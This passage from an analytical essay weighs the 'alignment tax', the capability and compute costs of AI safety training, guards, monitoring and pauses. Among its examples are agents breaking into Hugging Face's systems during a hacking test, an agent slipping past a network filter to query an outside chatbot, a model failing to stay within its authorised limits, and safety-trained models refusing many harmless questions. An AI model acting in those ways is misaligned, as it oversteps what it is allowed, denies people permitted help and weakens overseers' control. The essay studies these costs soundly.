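| Examples in the model's own words, DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1, 7 billion | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| Same, R1-ACT | s1.1, 7 billion | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| Same, STAR-1 | s1.1, 7 billion | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| LoRA (Wang and colleagues) | Gemma-2, 9 billion | 41.1 | 31.3 | 35.0 | 38% | 92.2 → 92.4 |
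| Same | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.4 | 33.9 | 65.2 | 93% | 92.8 → 92.0 |
| LoRA started from safety directions | Gemma-2, 9 billion | 41.1 | 31.3 | 40.4 | 93% | 92.2 → 99.6 |
| Checkable rewards (Sun and colleagues) | R1-Distill, 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 83% | 82.8 → 92.8 |
| Same | R1-Distill, 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 111% | 87.2 → 94.3 |

The percentage of the loss recovered partly reflects how bad the plain training was. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples recovers 77% of a large loss but still leaves the model 9 points down. Checkable rewards recover 83% of a small loss and leave it less than 1 point down. The figures for Wang and colleagues are also only approximate, because they caution that the original models' scores aren't directly comparable with the fine-tuned models' scores.

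### Averaging the weights

The simplest remedy requires no further training of the model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took a model's weights from before preference training, θ₀, and after it, θ, and blended them:

θ<sub>blend</sub> = (1 − *a*) θ₀ + *a* θ.

If a weight was 0.30 before preference training and 0.34 after, a blend with *a* = 0.5 sets it to 0.32. The result is one model of the original size, so it needs no extra computation per answer. Setting *a* to 0 recovers every lost point but removes all the preference training, so judging the method requires the whole curve rather than a single score.

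Researchers trained OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense scores improved for a while and then fell too.

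Lin and colleagues then compared blending with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the model to stay close to its earlier outputs. All of these methods reduced forgetting, and all gave up some reward. Blending gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the other methods at nearly every setting. On two of three kinds of test, it also beat mixing in pretraining text, the remedy OpenAI used for InstructGPT, even when there was four times as much added text as alignment data. They suspect that even this much text was too small a sample of the pretraining data to cover everything the model could forget.

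The researchers argue that averaging the two models works because they rely on partly different features of the text. The blend can use both sets, so it matters less when one feature is misleading. Averaging should help most where the two tasks are similar, as they probably are in a network's early layers, since following instructions and translating French both need a good representation of words. When the researchers blended only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores rose, so at least some of the original loss in test scores was unnecessary for alignment.

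They then chose a separate proportion for the early, middle and late layers, keeping the average proportion fixed. This beat a uniform blend, as Young's geometric theory later predicted for layers whose angles differ. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly worse than dividing it into three, probably because the extra settings fitted the reward too closely.

On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, the layered blend raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Its answers also beat GPT-4's 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. These comparisons use the finished assistant as the baseline, so they don't show how much of the original loss was recovered. The win rate also measures how much a judge likes the answers, not whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Research on weight averaging provides good evidence that developers can remove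 much of the capability loss from preference training, but weaker evidence about refusals. Lin and colleagues say their method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

### Low-rank safety training

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* suggests why small corrections damage reasoning less than full training does. The researchers measured how full safety training changed a 14-billion-parameter model. In most layers, the changes had a *stable rank* of about 40 to 100, meaning that a table of weights changed substantially in roughly that many directions. Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction, or a few, so most of the changes were probably unnecessary for refusing, and any of them could disturb reasoning.

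Researchers trained three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on DirectRefusal and measured safety and reasoning after each pass through the data. Most of the LoRA copies scored high on both, with reasoning tested on maths, science and programming. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning improved a little, while the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at competition maths and programming. Updating only the middle 16 of the larger model's 48 layers was often enough. The researchers tested plain harmful requests but not jailbreaks, so they showed that the two methods are equally safe only on the easier kind of request.

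Some programming tests begin the model's answer for it with a line announcing a working script. The researchers explain in their appendix that they removed this line because it helped the fully trained models, which often refused to write the code without it. Part of the programming loss was therefore refusal of harmless tasks, which should be easier to fix than an inability to program.

They also analyse a toy model in which both reasoning and safety are linear maps. Full training on the safety task overwrites the base task completely. With LoRA at rank *r*, if the safety task needs only rank *r*<sub>s</sub>, the damage to the base task is at most about

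*C* × (*r* − *r*<sub>s</sub>) / *D*,

where *C* is a fixed constant that sets the scale of the loss, and *D* is the base task's intrinsic dimension, which is large if the task is spread over many directions. With one unnecessary rank and *D* = 118.5, the bound is under 1% of *C*. With *D* = 1.2, it is 83%. A broad skill such as reasoning should survive a sloppy choice of rank much better than a narrow one.

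The proof assumes that the two tasks occupy directions at right angles to each other, which leaves out the overlap in subject matter that Young calls irreducible. So the theory explains how LoRA avoids needless damage, but not whether any damage is unavoidable.

The result did not carry over to the researchers' own test on a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant without long reasoning, where LoRA no longer gave a good balance. They attribute this to instruction following being a narrower skill. But when Wang and colleagues used ordinary LoRA on a Llama model that wasn't a reasoning model either, it kept nearly all its ability. On Gemma, the same method recovered only about 38% of the lost ability. All three of their models were also slightly easier to break with an automated attack after ordinary LoRA than after full training. Starting LoRA from safety directions fixed both problems on the 9-billion-parameter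 Gemma, but it made little difference to capability in the 2-billion one.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also favours LoRA. It treats safety as a subject like medicine or law, which a developer can keep in a separate set of corrections. The researchers compared this approach with full training on safety data alone and on a mixture of safety and general data, using 4,000 jailbreak examples. Because the corrections are separate, a developer can measure the alignment tax by running the same model with and without them, which supplies the missing helpful-only baseline. But anyone who obtains the model's weights can leave the corrections out just as easily.

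### Examples in the model's own words

Before training, Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, first the reasoning and then the answer. They kept the original text when a filter rejected a rewrite for running past 5,000 tokens or commenting on the rewriting task.

Xie and colleagues report the gains as "+30.2%" for DirectRefusal and "+21.2%" for R1-ACT, both in percentage points of reasoning accuracy. The R1-ACT result is the cleaner evidence that rewriting removes a real loss of accuracy, because safety barely changed. The average safety score was the same, and the rate of harmful answers on a separate test stayed at about 40%, so neither version was very safe.

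The benefit of rewriting is less certain for DirectRefusal. On a set of jailbreak prompts, unsafe answers rose from 1.2% with the original examples to 8.8% with the rewritten ones, so some of the 30-point gain may have come from giving up safety. Training on only 100 of the original DirectRefusal examples left reasoning accuracy at 56.6%, compared with 48.7% for the full rewritten set. If both figures come from the same tests, and if 100 examples make the model about as safe, then training on fewer examples works better than rewriting them. Comparing the two methods at the same safety score would show which preserves more reasoning accuracy.

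With all three datasets, the model still scored 9 to 16 points lower after training on the rewritten examples than it did before training. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains at most part of the drop.

### Checkable rewards and protected gradients

Sun and colleagues came closest to removing the loss. Their method starts with a short course of supervised training on 100 safety prompts and continues with reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety, maths, programming and general questions. For maths the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and for programming on whether the code passes its tests. For safety, another model grades four things:

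- whether the reasoning recognises the danger
- whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content
- whether they agree with each other
- whether the refusal offers useful advice.

The safety rewards are "checkable" only in a loose sense, since they rely on a model's judgment guided by written notes for each prompt.

The distinctive step comes when the safety gradient *g*<sub>s</sub> and the reasoning gradient *g*<sub>r</sub> have a negative inner product. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

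*g̃*<sub>s</sub> = *g*<sub>s</sub> − (⟨*g*<sub>s</sub>, *g*<sub>r</sub>⟩ / ‖*g*<sub>r</sub>‖²) *g*<sub>r</sub>.

Suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6, and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8). To a first approximation, the update no longer affects reasoning, and it keeps 80% of its length. Progress on safety is slower, but more training steps can make up for that. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the correction would remove the entire safety update. To avoid shrinking the update too much, the method also picks the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

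This protection holds only to first order. Second-order effects build up over many steps, although keeping the steps small limits them. The protection also covers only the skills in the reasoning data, so if a developer leaves out organic chemistry, training may weaken the model's ability in it.

Compared with ordinary supervised training on STAR-1, the method produced models that were safer and more capable at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Two of the three ended with a higher average score than before any safety training. This apparent negative tax is overstated, because the models had also received extra training in maths and programming. A careless competitor could give its model only that extra training, and Sun and colleagues' main results don't include such a model. The tests are also small. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 0.7 points to the five-test average,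 more than the 14-billion-parameter model's whole gain. The 7-billion-parameter model also lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which can't be seen from its average.

The method still caused over-refusal. Safety training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7% on three sets of harmless questions designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Adding harmless examples to the training brought this down to 22.3%, better than STAR-1's 35% but still nearly five times the starting rate. The matching safety scores suggest that the strong reasoning results come from the version trained without those examples, which refused almost half of the harmless questions.

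Several of these experiments improved both scores and safety, so the fourth premise, that scores can recover only if safety declines, is false for at least part of the drop in scores. None of these remedies is a complete solution, however, and most of the tests used models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Safety from the start of training

Each of these remedies repairs or limits damage to a model that has already learned its skills. Developers can also put safety into pretraining, so that the model has less to unlearn. An early example is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023). They scored the training text with a reward model and marked each passage as good or bad. The language model learned from both kinds, and at inference they prompted it to produce the good kind. In small models, this cut undesirable output by up to a factor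 of ten while keeping performance on ordinary tasks.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) changes the training text. One of its prompts has a model rewrite harmful material as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-aged child. The parent must keep the original ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and say nothing that would be unsafe out of context. A model trained on this text still learns that a dangerous thing exists, but also learns a reason for caution.

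In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool needs other protection.

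Filtering deliberately removes an ability for every user. A vaccine researcher can't get it back by proving who she is, unless the developer also trains an unfiltered model. Most users lose little because the model's other abilities are undamaged, but that doesn't help the few who need the filtered subject.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies what models learn from text about AI itself, and adds synthetic documents to the ordinary training mix. This requires no new algorithm and apparently no filtering of the remaining data. It adds to the benefit of later safety training but doesn't replace that training. The researchers report a marginal reduction in general capabilities and are optimistic that minor changes would fix it, which is reasonable but hasn't yet been shown.

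Writing synthetic text takes computation, though probably not much compared with pretraining. Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and reading or writing a token takes about two. Suppose a developer pretrains a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and uses an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite 1% of them. The training takes

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²² operations.

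Reading 10 billion tokens and writing 10 billion more takes about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.8% of that. The developer does this only once, and the finished model's answers need no more computation than before. The larger obstacle is measuring the effect on capability, because a proper test requires pretraining a second model without the safety text, which few developers will do at full size.

### Would smaller models be cheaper?

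The other half of the fourth premise is that using smaller models could avoid the alignment tax. This could mean a smaller guard model, a smaller main model, or a smaller model that reasons for longer.

A smaller guard saves computation but makes more mistakes, as Google's Flash Lite did compared with Flash, so shrinking the guard doesn't improve the tradeoff between the two. Anthropic cut extra computation from 23.7% to about 1% mostly by running a compute-intensive guard on less traffic and reserving it for difficult cases. Self-assessment likewise keeps a capable reviewer and gives it little new text to process.

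A smaller main model saves far more, but users notice. Sun and colleagues' results allow a comparison within one family of reasoning models:

| R1-Distill model | Average of five tests | Competition maths (AIME) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, no added safety training | 45.9 | 30.0 | 41.4 | 67.1% |
| 7 billion, no added safety training | 65.5 | 56.7 | 48.6 | 47.9% |
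| 14 billion, no added safety training | 73.4 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 23.3% |
| 14 billion, STAR-1 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 0.3% |
| 14 billion, checkable rewards | 73.8 | 70.0 | 64.6 | 0.0% |

Going from 14 billion parameters to 7 billion halves the computation per token and lowers the average score by about 8 points. That is more than the 14-billion model loses from STAR-1, the worse of the two kinds of safety training shown. The smaller model did worse on four of the five tests and led by about one percentage point on the fifth, a set of short programming problems.

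The smaller models weren't safer either. With no added safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to twice as many harmful requests as the 14-billion-parameter one. A developer who shrinks the model still has to make it safe, which may be harder. Bai and colleagues' larger preference models were also better at reconciling helpfulness with harmlessness, so shrinking a model to offset the compute used for safety may weaken the judgment it needs to be safe.

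### Smaller models that think longer

A small model can make up for some of its weakness by writing more reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies this option because it could improve safety. *Monitorability* is how well an observer, usually another model, can detect or predict misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor because the model writes down more of its work.

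OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a large model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller one on a high setting. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more computation in total. OpenAI calls this extra computation the *monitorability tax*.

The size of the tax depends on both the model and the amount of text. If the small model has half the parameters and writes three times as many tokens to reach the same score, it uses

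0.5 × 3 = 1.5

times the computation, so the compute-equivalent tax is 50%. If it needs only 1.8 times as many tokens, it uses 10% less and there is no tax. These numbers are illustrative, but OpenAI's finding was that the trade typically falls on the expensive side. Users would also wait longer, unless the smaller model wrote much faster.

In the measured case, then, using a smaller model improves safety but takes more computation, so a developer short of computation would choose the large model, contrary to the premise. Longer reasoning also can't replace everything that size provides. It helps with a maths problem that the model can work through in steps, but much less with a fact that the model never stored. The 19-point gap in broad knowledge between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models suggests that the smaller one lacks many such facts.

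### A 20% smaller model or a better guard

Suppose a main model uses 100 units of computation and its guard uses 25, an overhead of 25%. To bring the total back down to 100, the developer could shrink both models by 20%, to 80 and 20. Or the developer could keep the main model and replace the guard with a two-stage design that uses 1 unit, for a total of 101.

Shrinking the models costs capability on every kind of request. In the table above, halving the model cost about 8 points. A 20% cut is about a third of a halving, measured on the logarithmic scale on which capability usually follows size:

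log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

At the same rate, the smaller model would lose about 2.5 points. The guard would also be weaker but would still add 25% to that model's computation. If the developer kept the guard at full strength, the main model would have to shrink to 75 units and would lose about 3.3 points.

Redesigning the guard gets within 1 unit of the target without changing the main model. Recovering that last unit by shrinking the main model by 1% would lower its score by about 0.1 points. This is a rough calculation from one pair of models, and the slope is probably different for larger ones, but even a good deal of error would not close the gap between 0.1 and 2.5 points. The third premise, that users get a less capable system, assumed a fixed budget per answer. Even under that assumption, a well-designed guard barely reduces the main model's capability.

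### What the model cannot see

Better training can teach a model that killing a Python process is harmless. A model that refuses that request has misunderstood the words, and a more capable model should make this mistake less often. Some other refusals happen even when the model understands the request. A security analyst and an attacker can send exactly the same request, with the same code and the same claim to be authorised, so the conversation alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

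For such requests there is a limit that no training can get past. The model receives the same text from everyone, so it has to treat everyone by the same rule. Let *p* again be the chance that a request is malicious, *H* the harm from answering a malicious one, and *V* the value a legitimate user loses to a block. The lowest average cost per request that the model can achieve by either answering or refusing is

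min(*pH*, (1 − *p*)*V*).

Neither more parameters nor a better training method changes *p*. A perfectly trained model would still be wrong about someone.

Partial answers can lower the limit a little. A model might explain how to close a vulnerability without writing the attack, which keeps much of the value for a defender and gives less to an attacker. This works only when the defender and the attacker need different things. Penetration testers must show that an attack succeeds, so the part of the answer they need is also the dangerous part.

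The remaining remedy is more information about senders. Verification of the kind Anthropic uses for Mythos divides them into groups with different values of *p*, so the developer can answer one group and refuse the other. Suppose 900 of 1,000 senders are legitimate and verified, and the other 100 include the only malicious sender. If the harm from answering that sender is 2,000 times the value *V* of answering a legitimate one, the best single rule is to refuse everyone, which loses 999*V*. Answering the verified group and refusing the rest loses 99*V*, because the developer still refuses the 99 legitimate senders it cannot recognise.

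## What the cost means for competition and forecasts

The argument's fifth premise is that the cost of safety is large enough to decide competition between developers. Even a 1% cost can matter in a market where buyers compare prices. Its effect also depends on whether rivals bear the same cost and whether it takes the form of extra computation or lost time.

### How a small tax could drive customers away

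In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines several developers whose pretrained models are about equally capable. One trains its model to be safer, which makes the model somewhat worse at, say, translation. Customers who need translation then have a reason to move to a developer that skipped the safety training. Businesses that reach a model through an API can switch cheaply, so the careful developer loses market share and other developers learn not to copy its methods. Leike therefore thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. He adds that a tax would discourage developers even without rivals, because customers pay less for a weaker model and every day of delay loses sales.

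Some evidence suggests that buyers are this sensitive. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a "sticker shock phase" among American companies and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Rivals also compete on leniency. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, Amodei said that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive biology models against Anthropic's, whose filters raise many false alarms.

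*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models the dilemma formally. Each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. This split describes a fixed research budget well, but it leaves out spending that improves both, such as training a model to make up fewer facts.

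### From extra computation to a higher price

A developer can cover a 10% rise in computation by raising prices less than 10%, because it also has other costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue of $16.3 billion. Increasing all of that spending by 1% would cost about $90 million, which Anthropic could recover by raising prices 0.55%. Increasing it by 23.7%, the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, would cost about $2.1 billion and require a 13% price rise.

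These are upper limits, because the bill presumably includes training, and the classifiers that guard customers' conversations don't run during training. On the same assumptions, prices would rise by Leike's 10% only if the overhead reached about 18%. The 2025 classifiers could have exceeded that if Anthropic had run them on everything, but the overhead of the 2026 ones is far lower.

A developer also has to weigh this saving against the risk of an accident. Suppose an incident that the classifiers could prevent would cost the company 10% of a year's revenue. The classifiers cost 0.55% of revenue, so they pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of such an incident by at least 5.5 percentage points. They may not reduce it that much. But most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people, so the classifiers could lose money for the developer and still be well worth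 running for society.

### Why customers might stay

Buyers want AI that works, and some of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, cited by Axios, found that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive", a complaint about results as much as price. Users preferred InstructGPT to a much larger base model, which suggests that making a model safer can make it more useful, although Leike cautioned that the comparison left out content restrictions.

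Anthropic's sales are also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the premise. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September 2026, meaning a group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900. Anthropic ran its bioweapon classifiers throughout that year. They didn't drive its customers away, though it might have grown even faster without them.

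Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over three months in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, mainly blamed the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. He also mentioned problems with how Fable retains data. If he is right, customers care much more about a lead in capability than about a 1% difference in computation.

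Competitors also have safety costs of their own. If one developer's overhead is *a* and its rival's is *b*, the careful developer's disadvantage is

(1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*) − 1.

With overheads of 5% and 4%, the disadvantage is about 1%. OpenAI has used up to 16% of compute for safety reasoning in some launches, and Google runs probes on Gemini, so *b* is not zero for the largest developers. It can be zero for a company that downloads an open model and runs it without checks. This reply therefore applies better to competition among the leading laboratories than to the market as a whole.

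Leike's argument applies when nobody enforces universal alignment standards. A law requiring the same checks from every developer would remove most of the advantage of skipping them. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's aims. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. That suggests Anthropic thinks it can sustain classifiers without a rule, but not a long slowdown.

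Such a rule may not be adopted. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September 2026 that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while President Trump rejected new rules. A national law would also do little about competitors abroad.

### Turning an overhead into a delay

Whether money or time matters more depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a sudden takeoff in which the first sufficiently capable system gains decisive power. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it finished 100 days late. In a gradual takeover of the economy, cost and performance decide the outcome, and timing hardly matters. Comparing classifiers with pauses therefore requires a common unit.

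Suppose the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* every year, and a safe system costs 1 + *t* times as much as an unguarded one. After *d* years, the safe system costs as much as the unguarded one does today if

(1 + *t*) / *g*<sup>*d*</sup> = 1,

which gives

*d* = ln(1 + *t*) / ln(*g*).

The careful developer can still release its system on the same day as its competitor and charge more or earn less, so *d* measures how far it trails on price rather than a delay in release. The gap stays at *d* as long as both developers' prices keep falling at the same rate and the overhead stays constant.

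Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025) that *g* was between 5 and 10. But an August 2026 analysis by Zhu suggests that the price of a completed task may be falling more slowly. This may be because a real task can involve long reasoning and several attempts, so its cost depends on more than the price of each token. The last column below uses a factor of 2 to illustrate a much slower fall.

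| Overhead | *g* = 10 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Anthropic's estimate for its 2026 classifiers) | 1.6 days | 2.3 days | 5 days |
| 5.3% (from Amodei's figure for some models) | 8 days | 12 days | 27 days |
| 10% (Leike's example) | 15 days | 22 days | 50 days |
| 23.7% (Anthropic's 2025 classifiers) | 34 days | 48 days | 112 days |

At the faster rates of price decline, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers put it five to seven weeks behind on price compared with a competitor that uses none, and its 2026 classifiers put it about two days behind. Even if prices only halve each year, a 1% increase in cost sets it back less than a week.

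The formula also converts delays into overheads. A delay of *d* years is equivalent to an overhead of *g*<sup>*d*</sup> − 1, so two full weeks are equivalent to 6 to 9% at the faster rates and 2.7% if prices only halve each year. If prices fall more slowly, a classifier's overhead is therefore equivalent to a longer delay, and a pause is equivalent to a smaller overhead.

### The pauses of 2026

Several safety measures in 2026 delayed developers by weeks or months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company then paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The two-week pause covered only one kind of training, and OpenAI began releasing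 GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If other work continued during the pause, it set the company back by less than two weeks, so the estimate of 6 to 9% is probably too high. A one-week delay would be worth 3 to 4.5%.

The next pause was much broader. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. That condition sets no end date, so there is no length to put into the formula.

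OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI lost the sales from that release, but it didn't necessarily lose the research.

Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). According to The Indian Express, the company also disclosed in its October stock-market filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

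The longest delay with known dates came before these pauses. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's earliest models of the Mythos class dated from February, but that the company waited for stronger cyber safeguards and opened general access only in June. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. At the faster rates, a four-month delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 70 to 110%. The true overhead was lower because selected partners could use the models in the meantime, but it was still far larger than that of the classifiers.

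By this measure, delay is the largest burden safety imposes, and the premise is much more convincing for delayed releases than for computation. But some of these delays may not belong to the alignment tax. OpenAI's summer pause followed a break-in by its own agents. OpenAI wouldn't have needed the pause if those agents had stayed within their limits, so part of the total delay came from insufficient alignment. An agent that ignores its limits is also a worse product, since few businesses would want it working on their systems. The Mythos delay is a clearer example of a tax, because Anthropic chose to wait when it could have sold the model.

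Careless competitors might not escape these delays for long. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, written in the summer of 2026, predicted that companies would first hold models back to avoid responsibility for a catastrophe, and that governments would then restrict releases and eventually internal research. In that case, a competitor would gain little by skipping the early pauses, though it could gain months if governments don't act.

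### What developers disclose about safety spending

Safety research also uses compute, and Anthropic has published a rough measure of how much. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) from 13 to 20 July 2026. For research led by AI agents, the share was 12%.

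These figures cover research, so they don't include the compute used to run safety checks on customers' conversations. They are closer to Leike's development tax. A developer that did no safety research could give its capability research about 6% more compute (100/94 ≈ 1.064), though its progress probably wouldn't speed up by as much, because extra experiments tend to be less valuable than the first ones.

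One week is a small sample, and the result depends on how Anthropic classifies research that serves both safety and capability. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* notes that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally, which makes the 6% conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computation, so a developer could spend a low share of its compute on safety even if many of its researchers work on it.

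Anthropic chose compute partly because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible way to slow that research. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, and that independent evaluators inside the company will monitor those figures.

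In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that every developer publish such figures. Each company would log all the work on its chips and sort it into capability research and everything else, and an independent auditor would check the result. Competitors could then trust a company that claimed to be slowing down, which would address the fear that others will cheat. Their sorting rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it counts any work that improves capability as capability research, so Anthropic's 6% would probably be lower under it.

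Larsen and Dean also propose capping the share of compute that goes to capability research. By their rough estimate, a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. By the conversion above, which is crude for a change that large, a year's delay corresponds to an overhead of 400 to 900%. Nobody could expect one company to accept that alone. They propose the cap to buy time for a more durable policy.

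### When people cannot check the work

All these figures describe systems whose mistakes people can usually recognise. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, explains why the tax might change as systems become more capable. Some safety problems have a solution that engineers can keep applying cheaply, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, such as computer security, need new work whenever the technology changes. If *C* is total investment in capability and *S*(*C*) is the investment in safety needed at that level, the required tax is

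*S*(*C*) / *C*.

The illustrative figures below show three ways this could go.

| Investment in capability | Solved once | Constant effort | Hard middle period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (1%) | 300 (30%) |
| 10,000 | 1 (0.01%) | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |

All three begin at 1%, so a developer can't learn which one it faces by measuring the tax at the start. Cotton-Barratt expects something like the last column, where the tax peaks and then falls to a lower long-run level. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability. He also points out that "safe" is a matter of degree. When people don't know how hard a problem is, as with AI, reducing the risk to 1% may take far more investment than reducing it to 10%.

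Today's safety methods that use little computation may stop working once people can't evaluate what models produce. If nobody can tell whether a long proof or a new chip design contains a hidden flaw, developers can't reliably label the examples they train a probe on, so the probe will be unreliable too. Leike expected developers to need AI systems to help people evaluate such work. Several models might have to examine each result and argue about it, which could use more computation than producing the result.

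Anthropic's research already relies heavily on automated checking. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its main internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before it took effect. According to Business Today, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, while a slower system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. Oversight can work with this little human review if the monitors catch the serious problems, but we can't tell from the low numbers alone whether they do.

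In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So today's figures may be a good guide for only a fairly short time.

Some evidence also suggests that the tax could be lower in future. Anthropic's self-assessments improve as its models do, and Bai and colleagues' larger preference models were better at reconciling helpfulness with harmlessness. If models' ability to judge safety improves as quickly as their other abilities, the required tax could stay near 1%. But both results come from tasks that people could still judge, so it is unclear how far they extend to tasks that people can't.

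Leike suggests that a very high tax might also be affordable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. He thinks even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable if humanity needs to find a lasting solution only once and can raise the money in time. But if every generation of models needs new alignment work, the costs will compound past 11% unless the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next.
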